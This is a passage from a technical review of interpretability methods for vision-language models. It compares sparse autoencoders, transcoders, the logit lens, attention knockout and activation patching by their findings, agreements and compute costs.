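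These links do depend on individual features, so the test built on them is more relevant. Damianos and colleagues took 150 answers by Gemma 3-4B, 100 of them hallucinated, and described each traced graph with five numbers, such as the length of its paths and the distance between linked tokens. A simple classifier using these numbers distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The distance between tokens had the most influence on the classifier. It averaged 64 in hallucinated answers and 70 in correct ones, but this difference could partly reflect the length of the questions or answers. They compared the classifier only with guessing and with always predicting a hallucination. A comparison with the model's own output probability, or with graphs built from SAE features, would show whether the transcoders add anything.

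Transcoders are a reasonable response to the complaint that SAEs ignore computation, but the earlier doubts still apply. Like SAEs, transcoders learn by reconstruction, so many dictionaries may fit equally well, and Korznikov and colleagues have not run their random baselines on transcoders. Transcoders also leave out the attention sublayers, which carry information from the image to the text.

### The same concept in pictures and words

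Two studies of image-text encoders seem to disagree about whether features split by modality, with some active only on images and others only on text. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, trained an SAE on CLIP's image and text embeddings. They measured how much of each feature's activation came from the image in matching image-caption pairs, and classed most features as cross-modal. Papadimitriou and colleagues used a similar measure on SAEs for four encoders, including CLIP, and found almost no features that were active on both images and text.

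The cut-offs probably explain part of this. Yan and colleagues called a feature cross-modal if its image share lay within one standard deviation of the average. If the shares have a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the features count as cross-modal whatever the average is. A cross-modal feature therefore has a typical image share for this SAE, but it need not be equally active on images and text.

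They also tested the classification by removing groups of features. Removing the image-dominant features lowered the probability of the correct gender for photographs of people from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing the text-dominant ones lowered it only to 0.828. This is close to what the definition guarantees, because removing features that are rarely active on images can't change the model's predictions for images much.

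Papadimitriou and colleagues find that many single-modality features point in directions almost perpendicular to those that separate images from text, so they don't conclude that pictures and words are unrelated inside these encoders. A "dog" feature for photographs and another for captions can have similar directions and be active on matching pairs. The SAE's sparsity rule may encourage such duplicates. If all image states share some component, a feature that combines "dog" with a little of that component can rebuild a dog photograph with fewer active entries than two separate features would need. The split would then come from the SAE, and the model itself would have something closer to a single direction for dogs.

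Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied a full VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using SAEs trained on visual and text tokens together. A VLM described the patches where each feature was most active. A language model then summarised these descriptions and the feature's text examples separately, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. They also designed a structured SAE, which groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another. It penalises features that are active in several groups and groups that use many features. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

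| Layer | SAE | Features with both an image and a text meaning | Of these, meanings agree | Agreeing features among all named features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | ordinary | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| | structured | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | ordinary | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| | structured | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| 15 | ordinary | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| | structured | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | ordinary | 66% | 31% | 20% |
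| | structured | 55% | 32% | 18% |

Most features in the ordinary SAE are active on both images and text, but they usually respond to different things in each. Even in the structured SAE, one feature was active on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Liao and colleagues report that their method makes features more consistent. This is true of features that have both an image meaning and a text meaning, but the method also leaves fewer of these features, so the overall share with one shared meaning falls outside layer 5.

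Some features do pass the test, including one that was active on images of dogs with their tongues out and on text that mentioned this. When a feature fails, the SAE isn't necessarily the cause, because the model itself might represent the visual and textual forms of a concept separately. The editing experiments by Kravets and colleagues give this some support. With an ordinary connector, adding a text feature's direction to the visual tokens almost never replaced an object successfully. An SAE feature named from text therefore needs a separate check before a researcher relies on its name for images.

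### What the SAE fails to rebuild

Every result about features concerns only the part of a state that the SAE manages to rebuild. The full state is

*h* = *ĥ* + *e*

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *e* the remainder. In Pach and colleagues' SAEs with 20 active features, *e* held about a third of the variance. It held 15% in the trained SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and under 1% in Liao and colleagues' SAEs, which allow up to 256 active features.

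The part of a state that an SAE fails to reconstruct can decide an answer even when it is small. Suppose the state at a door has a component of length 10 that means "door", and one of length 1 that points one way for wood and the opposite way for metal. An SAE that reconstructs only the first component loses about 1% of the squared length, but that 1% distinguishes wood from metal. Training encourages such omissions because leaving out a small or rare component adds little to the loss. The lack of an active feature for a material is therefore poor evidence that the state doesn't contain the information.

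Researchers often check an SAE by running the model on the reconstruction *ĥ* instead of the original state *h* and measuring how much worse it predicts the next word. Ghosh and colleagues use a score that compares this decline with the decline caused by setting the whole state to zero. This is better than measuring explained variance because it tests the effect on the model's predictions. But zeroing a state is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, and an average over ordinary text can hide a failure on one kind of question.

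The remainder also affects experiments that edit features. Cho et al. subtracted a feature from the original state, which leaves *e* in place. Pach et al. and Zhang, Shen et al. edited a feature and then passed on the reconstruction, which also deletes *e*. In those experiments, a changed answer could come from the missing remainder, so the right comparison is a run that passes on the unedited reconstruction.

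Activation patching can directly test what *e* contains. A researcher could run the model on a photograph of a wooden door, keep *ĥ*, and replace *e* with the *e* from a photograph of a metal door. If the answer changes to "metal", the model was using information for which the SAE has no feature.

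## What each method costs

Controls such as retraining an SAE or testing 250 random sets of heads multiply the compute an experiment needs, so what a researcher can check depends partly on how much compute a single run takes. The logit lens adds less than one forward pass per image in LLaVA-1.5. Knockout can take hundreds of thousands of passes, and an SAE needs a large training run before researchers can use it to describe anything.

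The table compares typical uses. Figures marked "est." are estimates that assume a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and one GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Real speeds could easily differ by a factor of two or three. The other figures come from the studies.

| | Logit lens | LatentLens | Attention knockout | New SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | LLaVA-1.5-13B, 5,525 images | index for one language model | LLaVA-1.5-13B, 5,525 questions, three cuts | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, one layer, 131,072 features |
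| Compute | 20 GPU-minutes (est.) | 2 GPU-hours, about 13 hours in all | 29 GPU-hours (est.) | 82 GPU-hours (est.), plus naming |
| Data | the images under study | 2.99 million captions | questions the model answers correctly | about 779,000 samples, plus 46,684 images for naming |
| Storage | 240 MB per image if all states are kept (est.) | 26 GB | one probability per run | 2 GB for the SAE, 41 GB of activations for naming (est.) |
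| Human labour | judging whether words fit | checking the automatic judge | choosing paths and controls | checking names |
| Access needed | hidden states and output head | hidden states and a way to run captions | control over attention | hidden states in bulk |

### Decoding every visual token

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 visual tokens and 32 layers, which gives 18,432 hidden states per image. Each state has 4,096 numbers, and the vocabulary has 32,000 word pieces. Decoding all the states takes

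18,432 × 4,096 × 32,000 × 2 ≈ 4.8 trillion operations

where the 2 counts a multiplication and an addition for each weight. A forward pass over about 600 tokens takes 2 × 7 billion × 600, or 8.4 trillion, so the full set of readings adds roughly 0.6 of a pass. A single layer adds under 2%. The cost grows with the vocabulary, and with 150,000 entries the same readings would take about 2.7 passes.

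Keeping every word's score would take about 1.2 GB per image at two bytes per number, compared with 151 MB for the hidden states. Saving the states, decoding them later and keeping only the top few words therefore takes less storage. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) do this for text-only models in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, recording the states during normal generation and decoding them together afterwards. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, this took 20 seconds for 500 tokens, while an earlier tool that reran the model for every layer took 833 seconds on the same four GPUs.

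The method also works on a 70-billion-parameter model split across four GPUs with 48 GB each. For 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, the saved states take up 1.97 GB for each type of activation. But Desai and colleagues record only the tokens that the model generates. To read visual tokens, a researcher would also have to record the first pass over the prompt.

LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with words in captions, takes more computation to set up. Krojer and colleagues needed about 2 GPU-hours to run the captions through one language model and 13 hours in all, including building the index. After that, a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image. The nine VLMs they trained could share three indexes because the language models inside them were frozen, but a VLM with a fine-tuned language model needs its own index.

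A much smaller index works nearly as well. In a test on three VLMs, 72% of visual tokens were interpretable with the full set of stored states, 67% with 1% of the set (about 250 MB), and 58% with 0.1%. But the smaller index gives less precise descriptions because it has fewer captions to match.

Evaluation adds to the expense. Krojer and colleagues made 24,300 calls to GPT-5 to judge the three lenses on the nine VLMs alone, and they kept the sample of patches small to limit this cost.

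### One pass for every cut

A layer-by-layer knockout study needs

passes = examples × layers × edge sets

The first experiment by Zhang and colleagues covers 5,525 pairs, 40 layers and three edge sets, which requires 5,525 × 40 × 3 = 663,000 passes, plus one normal run per pair. With a 13-billion-parameter model and about 600 tokens per pass, this takes roughly 29 GPU-hours. Their main results use six edge sets, which doubles the figure. Each pass would take more than three times as long in LLaVA-v1.6, which has a longer image input.

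Sampling 500 pairs and every fourth layer reduces the same three cuts to 500 × 10 × 3 = 15,000 passes, about 44 times fewer. Random error grows by a factor of about 3.3 because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A nine-layer window still covers every layer at this spacing, but the curve could miss the recovery between Zhang and colleagues' two drops. A researcher could start with widely spaced layers, then test every layer in the ranges where the answer changes.

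When the image comes first in the prompt, blocking text tokens from attending to other tokens doesn't change the states at the visual tokens. A researcher can compute the visual tokens' keys and values once per image, which takes about half a gigabyte in the 13B model, and rerun only the text after the image. If that text is 20 tokens long, each run needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of a full run. To get most of this benefit, the researcher has to batch many runs together, because otherwise the GPU loads all 13 billion weights to process only 20 tokens.

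A custom mask is easy to add to a plain implementation of attention, which stores a score for every pair of positions. Many models use fast attention kernels, optimised GPU routines that save memory by processing the scores in small blocks without storing them all. Some of these kernels support only a built-in causal mask, so the researcher has to switch to a kernel that supports custom masks or to the plain implementation.

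With 600 tokens and 40 heads, the full attention grid takes about 29 MB per layer. With 10,000 tokens, which several detailed images can reach, it takes 8 GB. The software may also ignore the custom mask without warning, which leaves the answer unchanged and makes the path look unused. A researcher can check for this by blocking the last position from reading anything except itself in all layers. If the answer still stays the same, the mask isn't working.

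### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of state entry and feature. Ignoring the small offsets, the total is

2 × width × dictionary size

This gives about 1.07 billion parameters for one layer (2 × 4,096 × 131,072) in the SAE that Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained on LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They don't report a token count, but at 2,000 tokens per sample, close to the LLaVA-v1.6 average in the knockout study, one pass over their 779,000 samples would cover about 1.6 billion tokens.

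Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the SAE itself takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or 28 GPU-hours. Running the VLM up to layer 25 to produce the hidden states takes another 54 GPU-hours. Saving those states would avoid recomputing them in later runs but would take up about 13 terabytes, so training programs often keep only a small rolling buffer of them. *SAE-V* (2025) reports that this buffer could hold only half as many batches with LLaVA-NeXT-7B as with another multimodal model, because image input uses so much GPU memory.

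Many SAEs take less compute to train than this. The *SAE-V* runs lasted 30,000 steps with batches of 4,096. If the batches count hidden states, that is about 123 million hidden states, a thirteenth of the estimate for Zhang, Shen and colleagues. The runs still used eight A800 GPUs. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features on LLaVA-NeXT, using a dataset of 1.2 million captioned images. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) used only the first 15% of the LLaVA-NeXT data, partly because of limited compute.

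At the low end of compute, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on one layer of Gemma-4 E2B. It made ten passes over 50,000 images with 280 visual tokens each, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Each SAE has about 19 million parameters and took roughly 1/600 as much computation to train as the 131,072-feature SAE. At this size, a researcher can easily repeat the training to check whether features reappear.

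A larger dictionary isn't always worth the extra compute. *SAE-V* tried several dictionary sizes and found that only about 30,000 features were ever active during training. But a small dictionary has less room for rare concepts.

An SAE trained on one layer doesn't automatically work on another. Training one for each of the 32 layers in the LLaVA-NeXT example would take close to 1,000 GPU-hours, even if a single run of the VLM supplied the states for all of them. Another model would need its own SAEs, and failed runs add more GPU-hours.

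### Naming the features

Storage is a problem even before anyone names the features. For the images Zhang, Shen and colleagues used, a full table of activations would take about 7 TB. They saved only the 256 active features at each token, which takes about 41 GB if each entry uses six bytes. In their supplement, they say that limits on computation and storage kept the image set too small and may have led them to classify some working features as inactive.

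Results from text models suggest how large such a sample may need to be. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran 10 million tokens through Gemma-2-9B in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE were never active. This fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. So passage length can also affect which features seem inactive.

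Several studies of text models report the cost of naming features through a commercial API. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a restricted pattern language. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) revises each description over four rounds of testing. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also use a paid model to score the descriptions. The last column scales each price to a dictionary of 131,072 features.

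| Study | What the price covers | Cost per feature | Whole dictionary (est.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Semantic Regexes*, GPT-4o-mini | description | $0.003 | $340 |
| *Semantic Regexes*, GPT-4o | description | $0.04 | $5,700 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, GPT-4o-mini | description with four revisions | $0.006 | $790 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | description and scoring | $0.0235 | $3,100 |
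| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | description and scoring | $0.09 | $12,000 |

Checking a feature's description can cost far more than writing it. The study of language-specific features spent $5 describing 540 features and $45 scoring the descriptions.

These prices are probably too low for a VLM, since the model that names the features has to process images. With the 72-billion-parameter VLM that Zhang, Shen and colleagues used, naming 5,000 features would take about 8 GPU-hours if the five images and instructions for each feature come to about 4,000 tokens. Naming all 131,072 features would take about 210 GPU-hours, more than twice as long as training the SAE. Two people checked 60 names in the study. Checking every name for one minute would take one person about 2,200 hours, more than a working year.

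For a narrow question, it is cheaper to choose which features to name than to name them all. To find features for an emotion, Zhang, Shen and colleagues took an image that expressed it, ran the naming procedure on only some of the image's 30 to 100 most active features, and picked the useful ones by hand. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* ranks features by their estimated effect on the answer and names at most 100 per prompt, for no more than $2.35, whereas naming all the features active on a typical Gemma-2-2B prompt could cost up to $122. But any feature the ranking wrongly leaves out never gets a name.

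### Released dictionaries

Researchers don't need to train an SAE if someone has already published one for the right model and layer. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 80 SAEs, covering every layer of the base-size versions of the image encoders CLIP and DINO, along with transcoders for CLIP. Each dictionary has 49,152 features. The toolkit also supports more than 75 image and video models and includes code for saving hidden states, editing them and applying a logit lens.

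With the released SAEs, users don't have to search for good settings or do the final training run. Joseph and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and a wide range of sparsity penalties. They found that SAEs for CLIP needed about 500 active features per patch to explain as much variance as SAEs for text models do with far fewer. Caching a CLIP SAE's activations to name its features would therefore take more space.

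Even a large collection of SAEs may not cover the model a researcher wants to study. LLaVA-1.5 uses the large version of CLIP, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers. The Prisma SAEs take hidden states with 768, so they don't work on LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens.

For language models, Google's Gemma Scope 2 offers SAEs and transcoders across the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used these SAEs and their published labels in text experiments on every layer of the 1B, 12B and 27B models. Anyone who applies them to images should first measure how well they reconstruct visual tokens, since text SAEs did this poorly in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B.

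### Access to the model

All three methods require access to a model's internal states, which a commercial service doesn't provide if it returns only text, perhaps with probabilities for a few words. If a company returned hidden states without releasing the weights, outsiders could train an SAE on them, and could apply the logit lens if they also had the final normalisation and unembedding. For knockout, the service would also have to let them change the attention mask, and for steering, it would have to let them write changed states back into the model.

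Outside researchers therefore work mainly on open models, and the resources each method needs affect which model sizes they choose. Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters for their large knockout study. Kaduri and colleagues applied knockout to a 76-billion-parameter VLM, but with only 80 photographs. Krojer and colleagues tested their lenses on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most SAEs trained on a VLM's language model come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

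## The three methods on the same questions: agreement and conflict

Searches in October 2026 found no study that runs attention knockout, the logit lens and an SAE on the same images and questions. Knockout and logit lens studies overlap, mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and some of them also use activation patching or a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states). Most SAE results come from other models, so they rarely cover the same model as knockout results, let alone the same images.

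### Where an object's information is

Neo and colleagues tested whether information about an object sits in the visual tokens where the object appears, or whether the image encoder gathers it in a few background tokens with unusually large vectors, called register tokens. They replaced chosen visual tokens with an average vector before the language model received them, then counted how many of LLaVA-1.5-7B's correct answers became wrong. They used open questions like the one about the bed, yes/no questions about whether the object was present, and requests to describe the image.

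| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Open questions spoiled | Yes/no questions spoiled | Object lost from description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and immediately around it | 33.4 | 87% | 51% | 72% |
| On the object and up to two tokens away | 60 | 92% | 64% | 77% |
| Ranked highest by gradient | 40 | 50% | 36% | 49% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 3% | 0% | 5% |
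| Random | 250 | 17% | 0% | 24% |

The register tokens hardly mattered. Replacing the 40 tokens to which the model's "yes" was most sensitive did less damage than replacing about 33 tokens chosen by location. So in this model, most of the information about an object stays in the tokens on or next to it.

The evidence is strongest for the open questions, where the percentages imply the model initially got 90 of 100 right. The figures in the other two columns are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. This suggests they come from about 40 images, although Neo and colleagues describe a filtered set of 4,318.

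The yes/no results also suggest that some information lies farther from the object. For that test, the researchers kept only images in which the model stopped recognising the object once noise covered its pixels. If the tokens on and around the object held all the information about it, replacing them with the average vector should have had the same effect, but about half of the yes/no answers did not change. Distant patches may have picked up enough information through the encoder for the model to answer "yes". The noise may also have misled the model more than the average vector did.

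Activation patching also points to a small set of tokens. Bhutani and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on a clean image and wrongly on a degraded copy, then restored the clean states at a few visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, they ranked the connector's output tokens by a gradient-based score. Restoring the top 11 repaired half as many answers as restoring all 576. Repairing that many took about 127 random tokens, or about 252 of the tokens with the largest vectors, so register tokens don't explain this result either. But the study doesn't show that the 11 tokens lie on the object in the question.

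The logit lens agrees on location, but its evidence is patchier, since fewer than a quarter of the tokens on an object decoded to its class name. How well the lens locates an object also depends on which score the researcher uses. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several scores distinguish an object's region from the rest of the image in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

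| Score | AUC, LLaVA-1.6 | AUC, Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest lens probability of the object's name | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Rank of the name among all words, layer by layer | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the name in the question to the image | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The lens probability in the first row is the internal confidence that Jiang and colleagues used to detect hallucinated objects. Here it did about as well as guessing, although the ranks from the same lens did well. Attention did best here, but in Jiang and colleagues' test the lens map outlined objects better than an attention map did. This is probably because these questions name the object, and attention from that word is a better guide than the model's attention in general.

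SAE features fit this picture least well. In the CLIP version of Kravets and colleagues' model, a text feature named after an object was most active on that object in only 20% of cases. But this measures only where one direction is strongest, and the model may use other directions to name the object.

### Direct and indirect routes to the last position

Neo and colleagues then applied knockout to the same 100 open questions. They left the object's tokens intact but blocked attention from the last position to them. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's performance that remained, where 0% would mean every answer was wrong.

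| Tokens the last position can't read | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the object and immediately around it | 100% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 89% | 67% |
| All other visual tokens | 88% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 82% |

Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours preserved only 13% of the correct answers, but blocking attention from the last position to the same tokens in every layer preserved 67% of performance. Roughly half of the answers therefore seem to need those tokens but not the direct path from them to the last position, so the information must also travel by other routes.

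Several positions could carry the information about the object. The last position was the "a" in "It is a", so the question, the role marker and the words "It is" could all still attend to the object's tokens. Kim and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 point to the role marker rather than the question words. Visual tokens after the object in the sequence could also have picked up information about it.

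Earlier research had suggested that LLaVA collects a summary of the image in the last row of visual tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked that row from attending to the rest of the image, and performance stayed at 100% in every window. The model therefore doesn't need such a summary for these questions, although it might still produce one.

The gap between 13% and 67% is only a rough measure of indirect flow, because the two interventions differ in other ways:

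- Replacement changes what every later position can read, in every layer, while the cut affects only one reader.
- The average vector could mislead the model as well as remove information. Replacing 40 random tokens spoiled no answers, so this effect is probably small.
- The cut increases the last position's attention to everything else, which could either hurt the answer or help it.
- No experiment cut the whole image from the last position at once. If the losses from the two rows simply added up, about half of the performance would remain, but they may not add up.

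Given these limits, Neo and colleagues' results conflict less than they first seem to with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found in their GQA experiments that the last position hardly needs to read the image directly. Neo and colleagues emphasise the third of performance that depends on this direct path, while Zhang and colleagues emphasise how much performance remains without it.

The two studies still differ in the size of the effect. When Neo and colleagues cut only the object's tokens in ten layers, performance fell by 18%, while Zhang and colleagues cut the whole image in nine layers and saw almost no change on most question types. The most likely explanation is the task, because many of the GQA questions name the possible answers, while a question about what is on the bed doesn't. QueryAttr, the one GQA type with a slight direct effect, doesn't list its options either, and Salazar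 and colleagues also found evidence, using patching, that LLaVA-1.5-7B names objects through the direct route. But the studies used models of different sizes and measured damage differently, so nobody has isolated the effect of the question.

### When the model stops needing the visual tokens

Bhutani and colleagues used patching to measure how deep in the model the visual tokens can still change an answer. They ran each model on blurred, noisy or dark images that had led it to a wrong answer, and after a chosen layer they replaced the states at all visual tokens with those from the clean image. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, this repaired 92–100% of the answers at the first layer tested and at most 2% at the last. The repair limit is the depth at which the share of repaired answers falls below half of its starting value.

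For three models, they also ran knockout on the clean versions of the same items. They blocked every text position from attending to the image at a chosen layer and all later layers. The knockout cutoff is the earliest starting layer at which half of the image-dependent answers survive.

They also restored the clean states at the text positions instead of the image positions. This tests necessity as well, because the states after a layer determine the rest of the run. A degraded run with clean text states has the same combination of states as a clean run with degraded image states. The experiment therefore shows both whether the clean text states are already sufficient and whether the clean image states are still necessary.

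| Model and questions | Layers in model | Clean text states repair half | Knockout cutoff | Repair limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 32 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMBench | 28 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMBench | 48 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GQA | 48 | – | 22.6 | 22.4 |

The decimals come from interpolating between layers. Bhutani and colleagues decided in advance to treat the knockout and repair boundaries as equivalent if the confidence interval for the gap between them stayed within two layers. Only LLaVA-1.5 met this test. The other three comparisons were inconclusive, including Gemma on MMBench, where the gap was 4.1 layers.

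The two boundaries might differ because knockout on a clean image tests whether the text positions have already collected enough information to answer, whereas repair tests whether the image can still override text states that contain the wrong information. In the layers between those two points, either the image states or the text states are enough to recover the answer. Bhutani and colleagues call these layers a redundancy band, and its width ranges from 1.3 layers in LLaVA-1.5 to 4.4 in Gemma. Consistent with this explanation, the knockout cutoff in Qwen2-VL and in Gemma on MMBench lies closer to the point where clean text states become sufficient than to the repair limit.

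On GQA, the repair limit for LLaVA-1.5 was about layer 9. The questions were of three types that Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, also used. They used a different intervention, knockout, and got a similar result on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the last clear transfer from image to question was around layer 10.

The logit lens points to later layers. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, applied it at the answer position of LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes/no questions about objects. The correct word didn't begin to score higher than the wrong one until about layer 21. The next table compares this with other results for the same model.

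| What happens in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Method | Task | Layer | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text positions have read enough of the image to keep half the answers | Knockout | Multiple choice | 10 | Bhutani and colleagues |
| Clean visual tokens repair only half as many answers as at the start | Patching | Multiple choice | 10 | Bhutani and colleagues |
| Cutting the object from the last position does the most damage | Knockout | Naming an object | 15–24 | Neo and colleagues |
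| The correct word starts to pull ahead | Logit lens | Yes/no | About 21 | Mann and colleagues |
| Tokens on an object are most likely to decode to its name | Logit lens | Labelled photographs | About 25 | Neo and colleagues |

On multiple-choice questions, LLaVA-1.5 has taken most of what it needs from the visual tokens about 15 layers before the logit lens can most easily read those tokens as words. The model can therefore use early states in which the lens finds nothing recognisable. Neo and colleagues say the model extracts information from states that have already become word-like. Their knockout results on object naming partly support this, since the damage was greatest in layers 15 to 24, but even on that task the model extracts much of the information before the tokens are most readable. Venhoff and colleagues' text SAEs, which fitted visual tokens well only from about layer 18 of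 26 in Gemma-2-2B, also measure how closely a state resembles text, so they may also lag behind the model's use of the visual tokens.

Kim and colleagues compared causal importance with readability more directly. They ranked LLaVA-1.5's attention heads by their effect on the answer and decoded the output of the top five with the lens. Most of these outputs decoded to words related to the answer. A few decoded to words about the background, and the outputs of some influential heads decoded to nothing interpretable. These are selected examples, but they show that even at the point of transfer, the lens can miss information that affects the answer.

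After the repair limit, visual tokens still contain readable information but have almost no effect on the answer. At the deepest layer Bhutani and colleagues tested, restoring the clean visual tokens repaired 0–1.2% of answers in the five models compared. Yet a linear probe on the average visual-token state kept 79–89% of its clean-image accuracy when the image was degraded, and lens readings past the limit kept 67–98% of theirs.

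The model may well have used this information in earlier layers, so calling it "unused" would be misleading. The probes and the lens also covered the benchmark in general, while the patching covered only questions the model got wrong on degraded images. High average readability doesn't show that the correct answer was readable in those cases.

### Whether a wrong answer means missing information

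Veikherman and colleagues studied the models' errors. A model that calls a glass table wooden may never have encoded that the table was glass, or it may have encoded this and failed to use it. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, with the possible answers listed in the question. LLaVA got about 39% wrong.

To test for "red", their probe decodes the visual tokens on the object at every layer and measures how many of the competing colour words rank below "red". A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers. A separate probe, which works best when it uses attention, checks whether the model has located the object. On held-out examples, the two probes together had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. For colour in LLaVA, the lens ranks did slightly better than a linear classifier using the whole hidden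 state (0.97 against 0.93), so reducing each state to word rankings lost little of the colour information.

The probe found evidence for both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, the researchers added noise to the object and calculated a lower bound:

1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (same share after adding noise)

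For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% after the noise. The bound for Qwen was 61.0%.

The bound assumes that when the evidence is truly missing, the probe reports it missing at least as often as it does on the noisy images. Nobody can check this directly, and it could fail if the surroundings give the answer away. A patch of grass might decode to "green" because grass usually is, even if the model encoded nothing about the colour of this patch. The probe also judges each colour separately, so it might accept both the correct answer and the wrong one that the model gave. Running it on the wrong answers would show how often that happens.

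A larger problem is that the probe uses every layer, including the last, where a visual token's state can no longer affect the answer. In Qwen, the evidence for colours and objects rises sharply near the end of the network. These states depend only on the image and the text before it, so the information must have been present earlier in some form. But the late layers may have done part of the recognition, too late for the text positions to use the result. The 70% may therefore include errors in which the colour wasn't in a usable form early enough to affect the answer.

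Veikherman and colleagues tested whether the information could be used. In every layer and head, they multiplied the attention weights from text tokens to the object by about 7.4 before renormalising. This corrected 25.2% of errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% where it had not. It also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong. The extra attention helped about twice as often when the probe had found evidence, which supports the diagnosis. But about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained, and the method needs someone to mark the object in advance.

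### Which signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones

Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between how focused a model's attention map was and whether its answer was correct, although users often take a tightly focused map as a sign of reliability. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, measuring how spread out the attention was and how many separate areas it covered. Across 3,090 items, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of areas (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with spread.

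Yet masking the 30% most-attended patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The two results are compatible because the model needs information from those patches but can still misinterpret it. In about 15% of 100 LLaVA failures, attention was sharply focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as the weather. Showing that the attended patches matter more than others would also require masking the same number of random patches for comparison.

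The finding concerns the overall shape of attention. More detailed patterns do contain some information about correctness, since a classifier trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers reached an AUC of 0.725. The next table compares signals on POPE, the yes/no questions about objects.

| Signal | AUC, LLaVA-1.5 | AUC, PaliGemma | AUC, Qwen2-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
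| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Logit lens margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The lens margin is the score of the correct word minus the highest score of any other word. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so nobody could use it to catch errors in practice. Given that advantage, 0.63–0.72 is surprisingly low. At the last layer, the margin is positive exactly when the correct word is the model's top choice, so it should separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. These values probably reflect earlier layers, or a mismatch between the form of the word the researchers tracked and the form the model writes, such as "wood" and "Wood".

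The margin is more useful for tracing a particular error. PaliGemma wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. The model's attention was tightly focused on the dog. In the lens readings, "Yes" rose relative to "No" through the first ten layers, but "No" was ahead by layer 14. The correct answer seems to have been available at the answer position before later layers overrode it, although "Yes" could also have risen early because it is a common reply.

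The linear probe has the best scores, but they need replication. For LLaVA, the recommended layer is 31 of 32, yet the study separately lists a linear probe on the final hidden state that scores only 0.620. Such a large difference between neighbouring states, or possibly the same state, is hard to explain. The probe did better than the model's own confidence in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A probe can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, so a high score doesn't mean the model represents its own errors.

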